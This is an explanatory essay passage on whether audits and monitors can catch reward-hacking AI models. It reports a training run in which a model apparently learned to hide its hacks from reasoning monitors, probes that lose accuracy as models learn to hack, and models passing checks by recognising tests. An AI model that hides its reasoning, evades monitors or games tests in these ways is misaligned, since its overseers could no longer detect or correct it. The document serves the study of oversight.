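OpenAI's alignment blog calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI has observed training versions of several frontier models explicitly reasoning about what the grader will reward, but a reward-seeking model might not write such reasoning down. If a model represented its grader in every task, attribution against an average baseline could miss it, as with the flawed Haiku model.

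### What happens when a detector's signal enters training

A detector can stop working if training rewards a model for avoiding it. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

Google then did something like this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says this was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training:

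- Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26 percent more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and hacks rose by 26 percent, as the indirect signs did, it would hack 126 tasks at the end. The number of hacks it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. The number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so the drop in vocabulary greatly overstates how much the model stopped disclosing.

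Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. The comparison covers only two runs, but the result fits the earlier warning, and Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has disclosed exposing written reasoning to grading pressure too, in his words "quite a lot".

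All of this concerns written reasoning, which is part of the model's output. A model can learn to leave out a word much as it learns any other writing habit. Attribution scores are different because an auditor calculates them from the model's weights and activations. If a developer never uses the scores in training, the Gemini result gives little reason to expect them to become less accurate.

The danger returns if the developer does use them. Suppose she penalizes the knee model whenever its input gradient on the hospital tag is not zero. The model can avoid the penalty if its output rises with the tag's brightness but levels off before full brightness, so that the gradient there is zero, as in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues. The penalty can't distinguish this model from one that ignores the tag. If the tag helps predict the label, the rest of the training objective favors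 the model that uses it. A penalty on Integrated Gradients scores with a blank baseline would close this loophole, though it might leave others.

Experiments with probes are closer to attribution than the Gemini run is, because probes also use a model's activations. Researchers have trained models while using a probe to detect reward hacking, and in some runs where the model learned to hack, the probe became less accurate. They disagree about why. The model may have learned to evade the probe, or its activations may have drifted from the ones the probe was trained on. In either case, a developer who relies on the probe will miss more reward hacking.

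*Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, sets a good standard for such experiments. The small model it trains must almost never hack at first and must learn to do so during training, and the instructions must never suggest a wrong answer. Otherwise, a model that seems to cheat might just have misunderstood the user's request. The gaming is less artificial than the Haiku model's because the researchers supply an opportunity and a reward but leave the model to discover the hack.

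Even a developer who keeps the audit out of the training objective can weaken it by repeating it. Suppose an audit catches 70 percent of flawed models, and she retrains and audits again each time a model fails. If all five of her attempts have the flaw and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

She would then release that one. To avoid this, she has to find out why a model failed and fix the cause, or keep a second test that she doesn't use to select models.

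### How much assurance companies can give

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Better training could well explain this. But a lower rate of detected cheating is as ambiguous as the missing vocabulary in the Gemini run, unless the test can also catch hacks that the model doesn't mention.

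In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that when companies test whether their own models behave as intended, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests. If it has, the test score is itself a proxy that the models exploit. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and she thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to speak of "auditing" companies' safety claims.

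Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a developer argues for safety under these conditions. It covers much more than gaming a score, because its subject is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report argues that it is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment throughout its behavior without the company knowing. It bases this on several weaker claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the way these models were trained, and an assessment of the finished models.

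Combining evidence like this is sensible, but it helps less if the checks fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks each miss 20 percent of misaligned models. If their failures are unrelated, only 4 percent of misaligned models pass both. If models pass both by recognizing that they are being tested, the figure could be as high as 20 percent. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

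Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

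That conclusion covers Anthropic's evidence as a whole, including behavioral tests and monitoring, not just attribution. Jurkovic and colleagues' review was also fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, although it removed nothing and their conclusions did not change. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

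*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight works today and how it could weaken as AI systems become more capable. If models write down less of what they are doing, transcripts will show less of their gaming, and investigators will need internal methods to find cases as well as to explain them. In the cases above, investigators using those methods mostly started from a failure, an odd answer or a suspicious transcript.
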